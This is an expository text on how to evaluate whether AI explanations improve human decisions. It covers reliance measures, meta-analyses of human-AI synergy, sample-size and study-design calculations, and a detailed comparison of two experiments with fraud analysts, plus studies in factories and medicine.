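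A weakness of these measures is that they include cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. In six of the 14 cases of over-reliance, the person had already made the same mistake before seeing any advice. Two newer measures leave these cases out. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who start out wrong switch to right advice, here 16 out of 24, or 67%. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who start out right resist wrong advice, here six out of 14, or 43%. This person is better at accepting right advice than at resisting wrong advice, so a panel that exposed the forest's mistakes would be more useful to her than one that made the forest more persuasive.

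In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, most published between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and eight under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched after seeing its advice, but neither measure shows whether people were right to do so. Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on which measures to use, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

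Twenty of the 22 studies asked people to decide before seeing the advice. The newer measures require this, but it changes the task. A fraud analyst, for example, sees the score as soon as she opens a purchase. Having to answer first probably makes her think harder, and Raees and Papangelis list interventions that force people to think among the few that improved reliance. A researcher could use the two-step procedure with some participants and show the advice immediately to others, then check whether the panel has the same effect on final decisions in both groups.

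### Whether the team beats both of its members

If a person alone is right 70% of the time, the AI alone 80%, and the two together 78%, the team is eight points more accurate than the person but two points less accurate than the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone call a gain over the person *human augmentation* and a gain over the better of the two *human-AI synergy*. Augmentation may be enough where the law or safety requires a person to make the decision. Otherwise, a merchant that cares only about accuracy should want synergy, because without it the merchant could just use the person or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate.

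Synergy is possible only if the person and the AI make at least some different errors. In the reliance table, both are wrong on six purchases, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 94% of the time. If the person had also been wrong on all 20 purchases the AI got wrong, choosing between their answers could never give more than 80% accuracy, however good the explanation. This overlap is worth checking in a pilot.

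In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each difference in average performance as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference divided by the standard deviation (how widely scores vary). If analysts' accuracy had a standard deviation of ten points, a $g$ of 0.5 would be a difference of about five points.

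Human-AI teams did better than people alone, with an average $g$ of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person and the AI, with a $g$ of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). The 0.64 may be too high, because there were signs that researchers were more likely to publish gains over people alone. There were no such signs for synergy, meaning gains over the better of the two.

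The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, teams beat both ($g$ = 0.46), and when the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI ($g$ = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
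| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the choice of participants could reverse a study's conclusion. Beginners who perform worse than the forest might make its results worse, while fraud analysts who perform better might improve them.

Explanations made no significant difference to either outcome in the meta-analysis. This is discouraging, but limited evidence, because the meta-analysis mostly compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and these also differed in task, participants and AI. Randomly assigning people to work with or without explanations within one experiment is a much better test. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so some explanations could have helped and others harmed even though the average effect was near zero.

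Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that studies typically had one session and no practice, with a median of 30 trials. Only ten of the 74 studies gave participants the right answer after each case in any condition. Synergy was clearly negative ($g$ = −0.31) when participants got explanations without this feedback. It was positive ($g$ = 0.30) when they got both, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true value could be zero.

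This is plausible, since people can't learn which explanations to distrust if they never find out when the AI was wrong. But no study varied feedback experimentally, and the positive estimate rests on only 24 results. Even if it is true, it would be of little use to the merchant, whose analysts don't get such prompt feedback.

More recent experiments show that people can outperform the AI, but not that explanations are the reason. Kruschel, Rosenberger and Bohlen (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, built a task around a model with systematic errors that people could find and correct. Their 42 participants significantly outperformed the model. They did equally well whether they asked about its explanations in conversation or through a question-and-answer tool, but the study had no comparison group without such help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative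 LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones. This analysis was exploratory, and some of the 24 probably beat the AI by chance, which can happen over a short series of cases.

### Why ratings can't replace performance

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included subjective measures, such as ratings of confidence or trust. But a trust rating describes an overall attitude. It doesn't show whether a person can tell good advice from bad in each case, which appropriate reliance requires. An analyst who rates her trust in the forest at six out of seven might follow its good advice and reject the rest, or she might approve whatever it approves.

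It also isn't clear which way a trust rating should move. If the panel shows that the forest penalises customers just for moving house, a sensible analyst will trust the forest less and make better decisions. A researcher who counted higher trust as success would conclude that the panel had failed.

The placebo studies provide direct evidence that satisfaction ratings don't show whether an explanation helps people. In the Social Security experiment, people found useful and placebo explanations equally satisfying, although the useful ones led to much better answers. In the chess study, satisfaction didn't differ significantly between people who got explanations and people who got none. That result contradicts the researchers' broader claim that almost any explanation makes people more satisfied.

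Ratings of understanding have a similar problem. In the 97 papers Rong and colleagues reviewed, explanations tended to make people feel they understood the model better, but their effects on measured understanding were mixed.

Ratings can still help explain why a panel failed. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring* (2026) sensibly uses objectively scored performance as the main outcome and reports people's impressions separately.

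### How many participants a study needs

Suppose the researcher expects accuracy to rise from 80% with the score alone to 85% with the panel. She plans to give each group, or *arm*, one of the two screens. To work out how many decisions she needs, she has to choose two error rates. A *significance level* of 5% means that if the panel made no difference, she would still wrongly report one in 5% of such experiments. A *power* of 80% means that if the five-point difference is real, she would detect it in 80% of them. If every decision were independent of the others, the number per arm would be

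$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.85 \times 0.15 + 0.80 \times 0.20)}{(0.85 - 0.80)^2} \approx 902$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures how much right-or-wrong answers vary by chance. The denominator is the squared difference between the two accuracies, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many decisions.

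The decisions won't be independent, however, because each person makes many of them. A good analyst's 30 decisions will mostly be right and a poor one's will more often be wrong, so 30 decisions from one person are less informative than one decision from each of 30 people. The *intraclass correlation* ($\rho$) measures this. A value of 0.05, which is an assumption here, means that lasting differences between people account for 5% of the variation in whether decisions are right. The *design effect* is the factor by which the number of decisions has to grow. With $m$ decisions per person, it is

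$$1 + (m - 1)\rho = 1 + 29 \times 0.05 = 2.45$$

The researcher therefore needs about 2,210 decisions per arm (902 × 2.45). If each participant makes 30 decisions, that is 74 people per arm, or 148 in total. The sample size changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Decisions per person | Intraclass correlation | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.05 | 103 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 48 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 74 |
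| 30 | 0.10 | 118 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 60 |

Doubling the number of decisions per person from 30 to 60 reduces the sample by only 14 people per arm. Even with unlimited decisions from each person, she would need at least 46 people per arm, because more decisions from the same people don't show how other people would do. A pilot can give a rough estimate of the correlation, but a small pilot will leave that estimate very uncertain.

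Covering every condition that involves people would take four arms of 74, or 296 participants. The studies in Raees and Papangelis's review averaged slightly more, at 309, but the standard deviation was 274, so many of them must have been much smaller.

Comparing the panel with a placebo can require a larger sample. If a placebo panel raised accuracy to 83%, only two points would be left for the real panel's content, and detecting that difference would take about 430 people per arm. The merchant may reasonably decide that detecting such a small difference isn't worth the money. The researcher should then say that her study can't separate the effect of the panel's content from the effect of having a panel.

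Measuring reliance also takes more people than you might expect from the total number of decisions. If the AI is wrong on 20% of purchases, each person sees only six of its errors in 30 decisions. Assuming the same correlation, 74 people per arm would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 40% in how often people catch those errors, but detecting a five-point rise would take roughly four times as many.

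### One condition per person or several

These calculations assume a *between-subject* design, in which each person sees only one condition. In a *within-subject* design, each person works under several conditions, so the researcher can compare each person's results across conditions, and differences in skill mostly cancel out. If each person reviewed 15 purchases with the panel and 15 without, the study would need about 58 people in total instead of 148, under the same assumptions. This is a strong advantage when participants are scarce. With ten fraud analysts, a between-subject design would leave only five in each condition.

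The disadvantage is that the order of the conditions can affect the results. People learn as they go and also get tired. Suppose the panel adds five points, and practice adds four in the second half of the session. If everyone uses the panel second, it will seem to add nine points. The usual remedy is *counterbalancing*, in which half the people use the panel first and half use it second:

| Order | First half | Second half | Apparent effect of the panel |
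|---|---|---|---|
| Panel first | 85% | 84% | 1 point |
| Panel second | 80% | 89% | 9 points |

The average is five points, which is correct. The researcher should also vary which purchases appear with the panel, in case one set is easier.

Even with counterbalancing, if the panel teaches people what to look for, those who use it first will keep some of the benefit after it disappears. If this adds two points to their score in the second half, they would score 86% without the panel, and the average apparent effect would fall to four points. An explanation that taught people everything it could might even appear useless. Placebos are particularly awkward in a within-subject design, because anyone who notices that one panel is nonsense may stop reading the real one.

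As a safeguard, researchers can compare only the first halves, before anyone has changed conditions. This comparison has less statistical power, but if its result is very different from that of the full comparison, the first condition may have influenced the second. A between-subject design is better when learning is likely or when the claim is about learning, as in both of Shymanski's placebo studies.

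### Analysing people and cases

The purchases are a sample too. If 74 people in each arm all review the same 30 purchases, the researcher has thousands of decisions but evidence about only 30 purchases. The panel might happen to work well on those, and recruiting more people wouldn't reveal this. A better plan is to draw 300 purchases and give each person a random 30. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, some experiments used as few as 15 images and others as many as 500.

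The analysis should then allow for differences among both people and purchases. Dinu and colleagues did this with their 796 workers, whose trials also appeared in random order. A common way to do it is a *mixed-effects model*. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ is right about purchase $j$, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{ij} + u_i + v_j$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the person sees the panel and 0 if not, so $\beta_1$ is the panel's effect. The term $u_i$ is higher for more skilful people, and $v_j$ is higher for easier purchases. Without these terms, the analysis would treat repeated decisions as independent and make the result look more certain than it is. The panel's effect may also vary between people and between purchases, and a fuller model allows for this. The figure of 74 people per arm does not account for differences among purchases,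 so it is best treated as a minimum.

A statistically non-significant result doesn't show that the panel has no effect. To support that conclusion, the researcher has to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, then show that the true effect is very probably among them. Lukassen and colleagues treated changes of up to about five percentage points as negligible and wanted at least 95% probability that the effect was that small. In one experiment, they compared a bare forecast with one accompanied by SHAP values, accuracy statistics and a written explanation. The difference was not significant, but the probability that it was negligible was only 35%, so the experiment was inconclusive.

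*Preregistration* means publishing the hypothesis, main outcome, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis before collecting the data, so that the researcher can't pick whichever version gives the best result. In the Social Security study, useful explanations led to significantly higher bonuses than no explanations, but not to significantly lower average error, so a reader would want to know which measure the researchers had chosen beforehand. A reader would also want to know whether the chess study's rule of removing attempts with more than ten mistakes was set in advance. A researcher who preregisters can still explore the data afterwards, as long as she labels those findings as exploratory. A preregistered study can still be poorly designed, for example with no placebo, too few people and a satisfaction rating as the main outcome.

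## One workplace evaluation run twice: explanations for fraud analysts

Researchers have tested the fraud panel twice with professional analysts, and the results seem to conflict. In the first experiment, by Jesus and colleagues, seeing the model's score made analysts less accurate, and explanations appeared to undo part of the damage. In the second, which Amarasinghe and colleagues first posted in 2022 and published in March 2024, seeing the score made analysts more accurate, and explanations mostly slowed them down. Both experiments used the same merchant, the same three explanation methods and the same three analysts.

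### The first experiment

The analysts, all experienced users of the fraud system, reviewed purchases from November 2019, so the researchers already knew which ones were fraudulent. Every purchase came from the review band, but the researchers picked them so that about half were frauds. The analysts could only approve or reject each one.

The analysts judged purchases in three stages: 200 from the transaction details alone, then another 200 with the score as well, then 900 with the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME and two methods for models built from decision trees, TreeInterpreter and a version of SHAP. Each method supplied 300 explanations, all shown in the same format so that analysts couldn't favour one for its looks.

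| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest purchases rejected | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The score saved analysts 15 seconds per decision but lowered their accuracy by 11 points, to barely better than chance. With explanations, accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher than with the score alone.

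The evidence for both changes is weak. The drop with the score (p = 0.08) was significant only because Jesus and colleagues used a 10% significance level instead of the usual 5%. The recovery with explanations wasn't significant even at 10%. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote, incorrectly, that the first study had attributed a significant gain in accuracy to explanations.

Part of the drop also came from the mix of purchases. The published percentages match 33 frauds caught out of 92 in the first stage and 26 out of 104 in the second. Analysts approved about three quarters of the purchases in both stages, perhaps because they were used to a queue with 15% fraud. A batch with more fraud therefore lowered their accuracy regardless of what the screen showed. If half of each batch had been fraudulent, the same rates would give 60.1% accuracy without the score and 52.7% with it, a drop of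 about seven points instead of 11. SHAP would give 59.5%, almost the same as the details alone.

After each decision with an explanation, analysts also rated the explanation panel. They rated LIME significantly lower than the other two methods for helping them decide faster, and their decisions were slowest with LIME. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one appeared in 90% of its panels. TreeInterpreter used 107 features and got the most favourable ratings. Jesus and colleagues suggest that analysts disliked LIME because its panels were so repetitive.

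### What changed the second time

Amarasinghe and colleagues thought the first experiment differed from the analysts' real work in ways that could have changed the result. In the second, they used purchases the analysts hadn't seen before and made several changes at once.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent purchases | 50% | 15%, as in the real review band |
| Possible decisions | Approve or reject | Approve, reject or escalate |
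| Main measure of good decisions | Accuracy, frauds caught and honest purchases rejected | Percent Dollar Regret |
| Purchases per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 for each method | 500 |
| Placebo panels | None | Random features, and irrelevant facts |
| Questions after each decision | Only about explanations | The same in every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | None | With all three analysts |

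The irrelevant panels listed facts like the seconds in the purchase's timestamp or the last two digits of an internet address.

### Counting errors in dollars

Percent Dollar Regret is the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses to wrong decisions. It depends on the value of each purchase and the kind of error.

When a merchant approves an honest purchase, it earns the price now and, by the researchers' estimate, three times the price in later business, so approving an honest $100 purchase is worth $400. Rejecting it loses less than that, because the customer may pay another way and may come back. The researchers assume the merchant loses the sale half the time and the customer's later business a tenth of the time, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the price, or $80.

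Rejecting a fraud earns and loses nothing. Approving one costs three times its price, because the merchant refunds the cardholder, loses the goods and pays a surcharge, and because a shop that misses fraud attracts more of it and risks penalties from card processors. In symbols,

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{(\beta + \delta\lambda)\,R + \alpha\,M}{(1 + \lambda)\,L}$$

where $R$ is the total value of the honest purchases that analysts rejected, $M$ the value of the frauds they approved, and $L$ the value of all honest purchases. The other symbols are the assumptions above: $\lambda = 3$ for later business, $\beta = 0.5$ for the lost sale, $\delta = 0.1$ for the lost customer and $\alpha = 3$ for a missed fraud. The paper gives $\alpha$ as −3, which makes sense as a contribution to revenue. But this formula adds up losses, so the value has to go in as +3, or missing a fraud would improve the result.

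Suppose an analyst reviews ten purchases of $100 each, two of them fraudulent. The possible revenue is 8 × $400 = $3,200. If she makes any two errors, her accuracy is 80%, but the loss depends heavily on which errors she makes.

| Errors | Accuracy | Loss | Percent Dollar Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest purchases rejected | 80% | $160 | 5.0% |
| One fraud missed, one honest purchase rejected | 80% | $380 | 11.9% |
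| Two frauds missed | 80% | $600 | 18.8% |

This measure is much closer than accuracy to what the merchant cares about, but it is noisy because a few expensive frauds can dominate it. If the missed fraud in the middle row had been worth $500, the loss would have been $1,580, or 49%.

The weights are also partly a matter of judgement. Amarasinghe and colleagues based them on data and on conversations with the analysts after the experiment, which is later than ideal. They report that their findings held when they varied the weights.

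### What the second experiment found

| What analysts saw | Percent Dollar Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest purchases rejected | Escalated | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
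| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

This time the score raised accuracy by almost six percentage points (p = 0.03). Nearly all of the gain came from rejecting fewer legitimate purchases, while the share of frauds caught barely changed. Because a missed fraud costs almost four times as much as a wrong rejection of the same value, lost revenue fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%. Amarasinghe and colleagues don't consider this an appreciable improvement.

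Accuracy would also have been a poor guide to choosing a panel. LIME had the highest accuracy and the worst Percent Dollar Regret, although neither difference from the score alone was significant. An analyst who approved every purchase would have been 85% accurate, better than analysts in any condition. If all purchases had the same value, she would have lost 13.2% of the possible revenue, more than analysts lost in any condition.

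The times include the penalty for escalation, which the researchers set at 600 seconds. If they added this to each escalated purchase, it accounts for about 35 of the 79 seconds with details only and 13 of the 51 seconds with the score. In that case, the analysts' own time fell by only about six seconds, from 44 to 38, and most of the published saving came from sending fewer cases to a senior colleague. This benefits the merchant, but how much depends on the assumed 600 seconds.

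Adding SHAP explanations to the score slowed decisions by 16 seconds (p = 0.01), and adding TreeInterpreter explanations slowed them by 14 seconds (p = 0.03). LIME added six seconds, but that difference wasn't significant. None of the three methods significantly changed lost revenue, accuracy or the share of cases escalated. Panels of random features did about as well as the real explanations, so there is no sign that the content of the explanations improved decisions.

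Analysts could tell the panels apart, however. They said they were sure of their decision 12% of the time with only the transaction details and 24% with the score added, and the real explanations raised this by more than ten further points. With random or irrelevant panels, they were about as confident as with the score alone. They also rated the information on those screens worse than the transaction details by themselves, although the screens included both the details and the score. So the analysts were apparently reading the panels, and the real ones made them more confident without measurably improving their decisions.

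Without the score-only condition, this experiment would have made the explanations look useful. Analysts were 12 seconds faster and five points more accurate with SHAP than with the transaction details alone, but that improvement came from the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to a 2018 trial with this weakness, in which Lundberg's team gave five anaesthetists a warning system with SHAP explanations and compared it with the doctors' unaided judgement. The system helped, but the trial couldn't show whether the explanations contributed.

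Ratings would have been just as favorable, and researchers in financial crime still rely on them. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) reports that 24 anti-money-laundering professionals rated a new kind of explanation much higher than a list of features for qualities such as clarity and usefulness. With the feature lists, they had to work out a suspect's intentions from scattered facts, a complaint that could plausibly apply to the fraud panel too. But the ratings don't show whether the professionals would have caught more money launderers with the new explanations.

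*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes how three analysts used a new detection system in their real work for a month to look for money mules, people who move stolen money through their accounts. The share of alerts that proved useful rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89%, an improvement due to the new system as a whole. The evidence for its written explanations is that the analysts said the explanations made alerts easier to sort.

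In interviews after the second fraud experiment, the analysts asked for something more specific than a list of features, such as how the highlighted features had lined up with past decisions. They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen to make relevant details easier to find. Chen and Talwalkar, who worked on the experiment, describe some support for this approach in a different task, matching papers with peer reviewers. Highlights from general explanation methods made people more confident but led to worse choices. Highlighting passages that resembled the reviewer's own profile led to better choices than no highlighting. That study used a simplified task and stand-in participants, so it is only a reason to try something similar with fraud analysts.

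### How much three analysts can show

The second experiment collected 3,500 decisions from only three analysts. The researchers couldn't assign some analysts to the panel and others to the usual screen, so they assigned purchases instead. Every analyst worked in every condition, which reduces the problem of differences in skill considerably. The researchers also adjusted the decision times for the analyst and the value of the purchase, and got almost the same results. But if SHAP suits two of these three people, no adjustment can show whether it would suit most fraud analysts.

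Even for these three, the experiment could easily have missed useful effects. With 500 decisions per condition, it could reliably detect only accuracy changes of about seven percentage points or more, even assuming every decision was independent. Smaller changes could matter a lot to a merchant with thousands of purchases to review.

The most worrying result is that analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone but only 38% to 41% with the real explanations. A drop that large would be serious for the merchant, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, too few to reliably detect a drop smaller than roughly 20 points. Analysts caught frauds at the same low rate with the random panels, so the real explanations may not have caused the drop. Any extra panel might distract analysts from fraud, or the difference might be due to chance.

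The fixed order of the stages also makes some results more convincing than others. Analysts always started with the details, then got the score, then the explanations, so some of the speedup attributed to the score in both experiments could come from practice. The slowdown with explanations is more convincing, because practice should have made analysts faster by then. Among the explanations, though, SHAP came first and the placebo panels came last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that this order may explain why analysts were slower with SHAP than with random features, because by the end they had had time to learn to ignore unhelpful panels.

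Practice could also have made the analysts more confident, and their ratings did tend to rise as the experiment went on. But practice can't be the whole explanation, because their confidence fell when they saw the placebo panels at the end.

The experiment differed from ordinary work in other ways too. The purchases were old, so no customer or merchant suffered from a mistake. The analysts also got no feedback on their decisions, and in the interviews they described this as an important difference from their normal work, where they learn from feedback. Analysts who found out each week which panels had misled them might eventually use the explanations better.

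A computer simulation of the same task offers limited support for the human result. For *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), researchers trained models to predict fraud from the information analysts would have seen. They found no significant difference between the three explanation methods and took this as agreement with the human result. But the simulation also had limited statistical power, so the agreement is weak evidence. Chen and Talwalkar also stress that these simulations measure how much useful information an explanation contains and don't imitate how people decide.

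### Why the score hurt analysts once and helped them later

The two experiments conflict mainly over the score, which lowered accuracy in the first and raised it in the second. They hardly contradict each other on explanations. Neither found that explanations had a significant effect on accuracy, and the first experiment was too small for its apparent gain to mean much.

The change of measure can't explain this, because accuracy moved in opposite directions in the two experiments. It does affect how we judge the second experiment, where the score made decisions more accurate but made little difference to lost revenue.

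The share of fraud is a more obvious possible explanation, and it clearly affects accuracy. But its direct effect is easy to remove by using the rates from each experiment to calculate accuracy for the same mix of purchases.

| | First experiment, without score → with score | Second experiment, without score → with score |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 36% → 25% | 49% → 49% |
| Honest purchases rejected | 16% → 20% | 19% → 12% |
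| Accuracy if 50% were fraudulent | 60% → 53% | 65% → 69% |
| Accuracy if 15% were fraudulent | 77% → 72% | 76% → 82% |

With either mix, the score hurts in the first experiment and helps in the second. So the share of fraud could have caused the reversal only by changing how analysts behaved or how useful the score was to them. This is quite possible, because the first experiment had more than three times the usual share of fraud. An analyst who read a middling score as she would at work would have been too ready to approve, which fits the fall in frauds caught.

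The escalate button probably isn't the main cause. Analysts escalated more purchases without the score than with it, and these were presumably the hard ones. Removing hard cases, or counting them as correct because a senior analyst would decide them, should make the results without the score look better and so understate the score's benefit. The button could still have changed how analysts handled the remaining purchases, for instance by making them less inclined to reject a purchase just to be safe.

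Practice may also have contributed, since the same analysts had already been through one such experiment. The difference could also be due to chance. If half the purchases in each experiment had been fraudulent, the score would have lowered accuracy by about seven points in one and raised it by about four in the other. The margin of error on that 11-point gap is about 12 points, even without accounting for all the decisions coming from three people.

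Amarasinghe and colleagues say that making the set-up more realistic led to vastly different conclusions. The comparison supports a weaker claim, that the changes together may have mattered, and it can't show which of them did. To find out, researchers would have to vary the share of fraud and the escalate button separately, and have analysts work with and without the score in each of the four combinations. At 500 purchases per condition, that would take 4,000 decisions, slightly more than the whole second experiment. Testing the effect of the measure would take much less work, because the researchers could calculate Percent Dollar Regret for the first experiment from the decisions they already have.

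## What evaluation in a real workplace requires

Even the second fraud experiment was a simulation, because the analysts' decisions about old purchases had no consequences. One analyst found it much less stressful than ordinary work because there were fewer purchases to review in the time available. A test on live work would remove these differences, but it would require much more from the researcher and the host company.

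### Four requirements and what they take

According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, a study needs a real task, real data, real users and sound inference to show that an explanation method is useful in practice. A researcher working alone can't supply most of these.

| Requirement | What it means | What the researcher has to secure |
|---|---|---|
| Real task | The task people will do with the system, scored by what the organisation wants to achieve | A partner organisation that agrees on the measure in advance |
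| Real data | Cases from the place where the system will run, however messy | Access to the records, and a reliable way to learn the right answer for each case |
| Real users | People who already do the job, whose usual performance is the standard to beat | Staff time, ethics approval, and protection from harm if the AI misleads them |
| Sound inference | Suitable comparison conditions, enough cases, and an analysis that reports uncertainty | Control over when the explanation appears, and freedom to publish a null result |

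Researchers can work with a workplace for years before testing whether their explanations change decisions. *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (Zewe, 2021) describes a project with a child-welfare department in Colorado, whose staff screen reports of abuse and neglect. Over more than two years, the researchers watched screeners at work, designed five ways of explaining a risk score, and ran several user studies. One design was a bar chart showing how each factor affected the score, and more than 90% of the screeners found it useful. But the researchers had still not tested whether it changed decisions on real cases.

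They did learn things a quicker study would probably have missed. They had expected screeners to like a comparison with similar past cases, but screeners worried that it would distract from the current report. A correct explanation could also look wrong. For example, three earlier abuse referrals might lower a child's risk score because the average in the database was higher, and a screener who saw this might stop trusting a model that was working properly.

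Agreeing on a measure is also hard because goals change. The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that managers often give them new guidance about what to aim for, and that the need for speed changes around events like Black Friday. A researcher should keep the same main measure throughout the study and record any new instructions, since these could change analysts' decisions as much as the panel does.

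In live work, an analyst's decision can affect whether anyone learns the right answer. If she approves a fraudulent purchase, the cardholder will probably dispute the charge, but if she rejects a purchase, the merchant may never find out whether the customer was honest. A panel that made analysts reject far more purchases could therefore look successful, because recorded fraud would fall and most of the lost honest customers would go unnoticed. Hospitals have the same problem if only patients with a suspicious X-ray get a follow-up scan. The merchant could reduce this problem by having senior analysts contact the customers behind a random sample of rejected purchases, without telling the senior analysts which purchases had been shown with the panel.

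Customers and staff both need protection. The merchant could leave the most expensive purchases out of the study at first, have a senior analyst recheck a sample every day, and decide in advance what level of losses would end the study. Analysts should also know that managers won't use the study's records to judge them. Otherwise, they might escalate anything doubtful, and the researcher would be measuring their caution.

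The right to publish is easiest to negotiate before anyone knows the result. Amarasinghe and colleagues withheld the merchant's name so that they could discuss their findings. Four of the nine authors worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, and the team still reported that the explanations hadn't helped. Other researchers have less freedom. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running experiments on how access to AI changes human performance. Of the 16 studies they discussed, the researchers didn't expect to publish three, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee recommended writing publication rights into the contract, but a team that depends on the company for access may not be able to insist on this.

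### What experiments with professionals have found

The best evidence that explanations can help professionals comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked workers to check 200 photographs of circuit boards for defects in 35 minutes. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board and, for each photograph, an AI score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of suspected defects. After exclusions, 48 workers remained. The team then ran a similar experiment online with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays.

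The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of defective items people caught and the share of sound items they passed. Someone who approved everything would score 50%.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
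| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Senoner and colleagues found that the heat map raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and 4.7 points in radiology (1.1 to 8.3), so the true benefits could be much smaller or larger. The heat map didn't slow people down in either experiment. On average, people who used it did slightly better than the AI alone, which scored 95.6% on the circuit boards and 82.2% on the X-rays.

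Factory workers with the heat map caught more defects, and they were better at following the AI when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. Radiologists found no more lesions with the heat map, but they raised fewer false alarms, wrongly flagging about 23% of clear X-rays with it and 32% without it (calculated from the published averages). With the heat map, they also overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions, so it may have made them more willing to accept whatever the AI predicted.

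The figures for wrong predictions depend on very few cases, however. The AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. Every worker on a task saw the same five mistakes, and a different five might have been much harder to spot.

The factory study, which Senoner and colleagues call a field experiment, is better described as a simulation with professionals. It took place on site with the available workers from one shift, but they judged stored photographs, and their decisions didn't affect any real product. The researchers kept conditions identical for everyone to exclude influences that would arise in normal work. This improved internal validity but left out some of what a live trial would measure. In both experiments, 14% of the images contained a defect or lesion, a higher share than the participants would normally see.

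It isn't clear why the heat map helped when the fraud panel didn't, but perhaps it was because a worker can compare the highlighted spot with the faultless board in a second or two. The fraud panel gave analysts no such quick check. When the researchers repeated the factory task with untrained people from Mechanical Turk, the heat map raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from knowing where to look, which doesn't require much expertise.

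Explanations seem to offer less protection when the AI is systematically wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians written descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as possible causes. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician reviewed nine cases.

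*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* showed clinicians predictions from an ordinary model and from a deliberately biased one. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 points over baseline when they saw the ordinary model's predictions with explanations, but fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased model's predictions. Adding explanations to the biased predictions did not reduce the harm.

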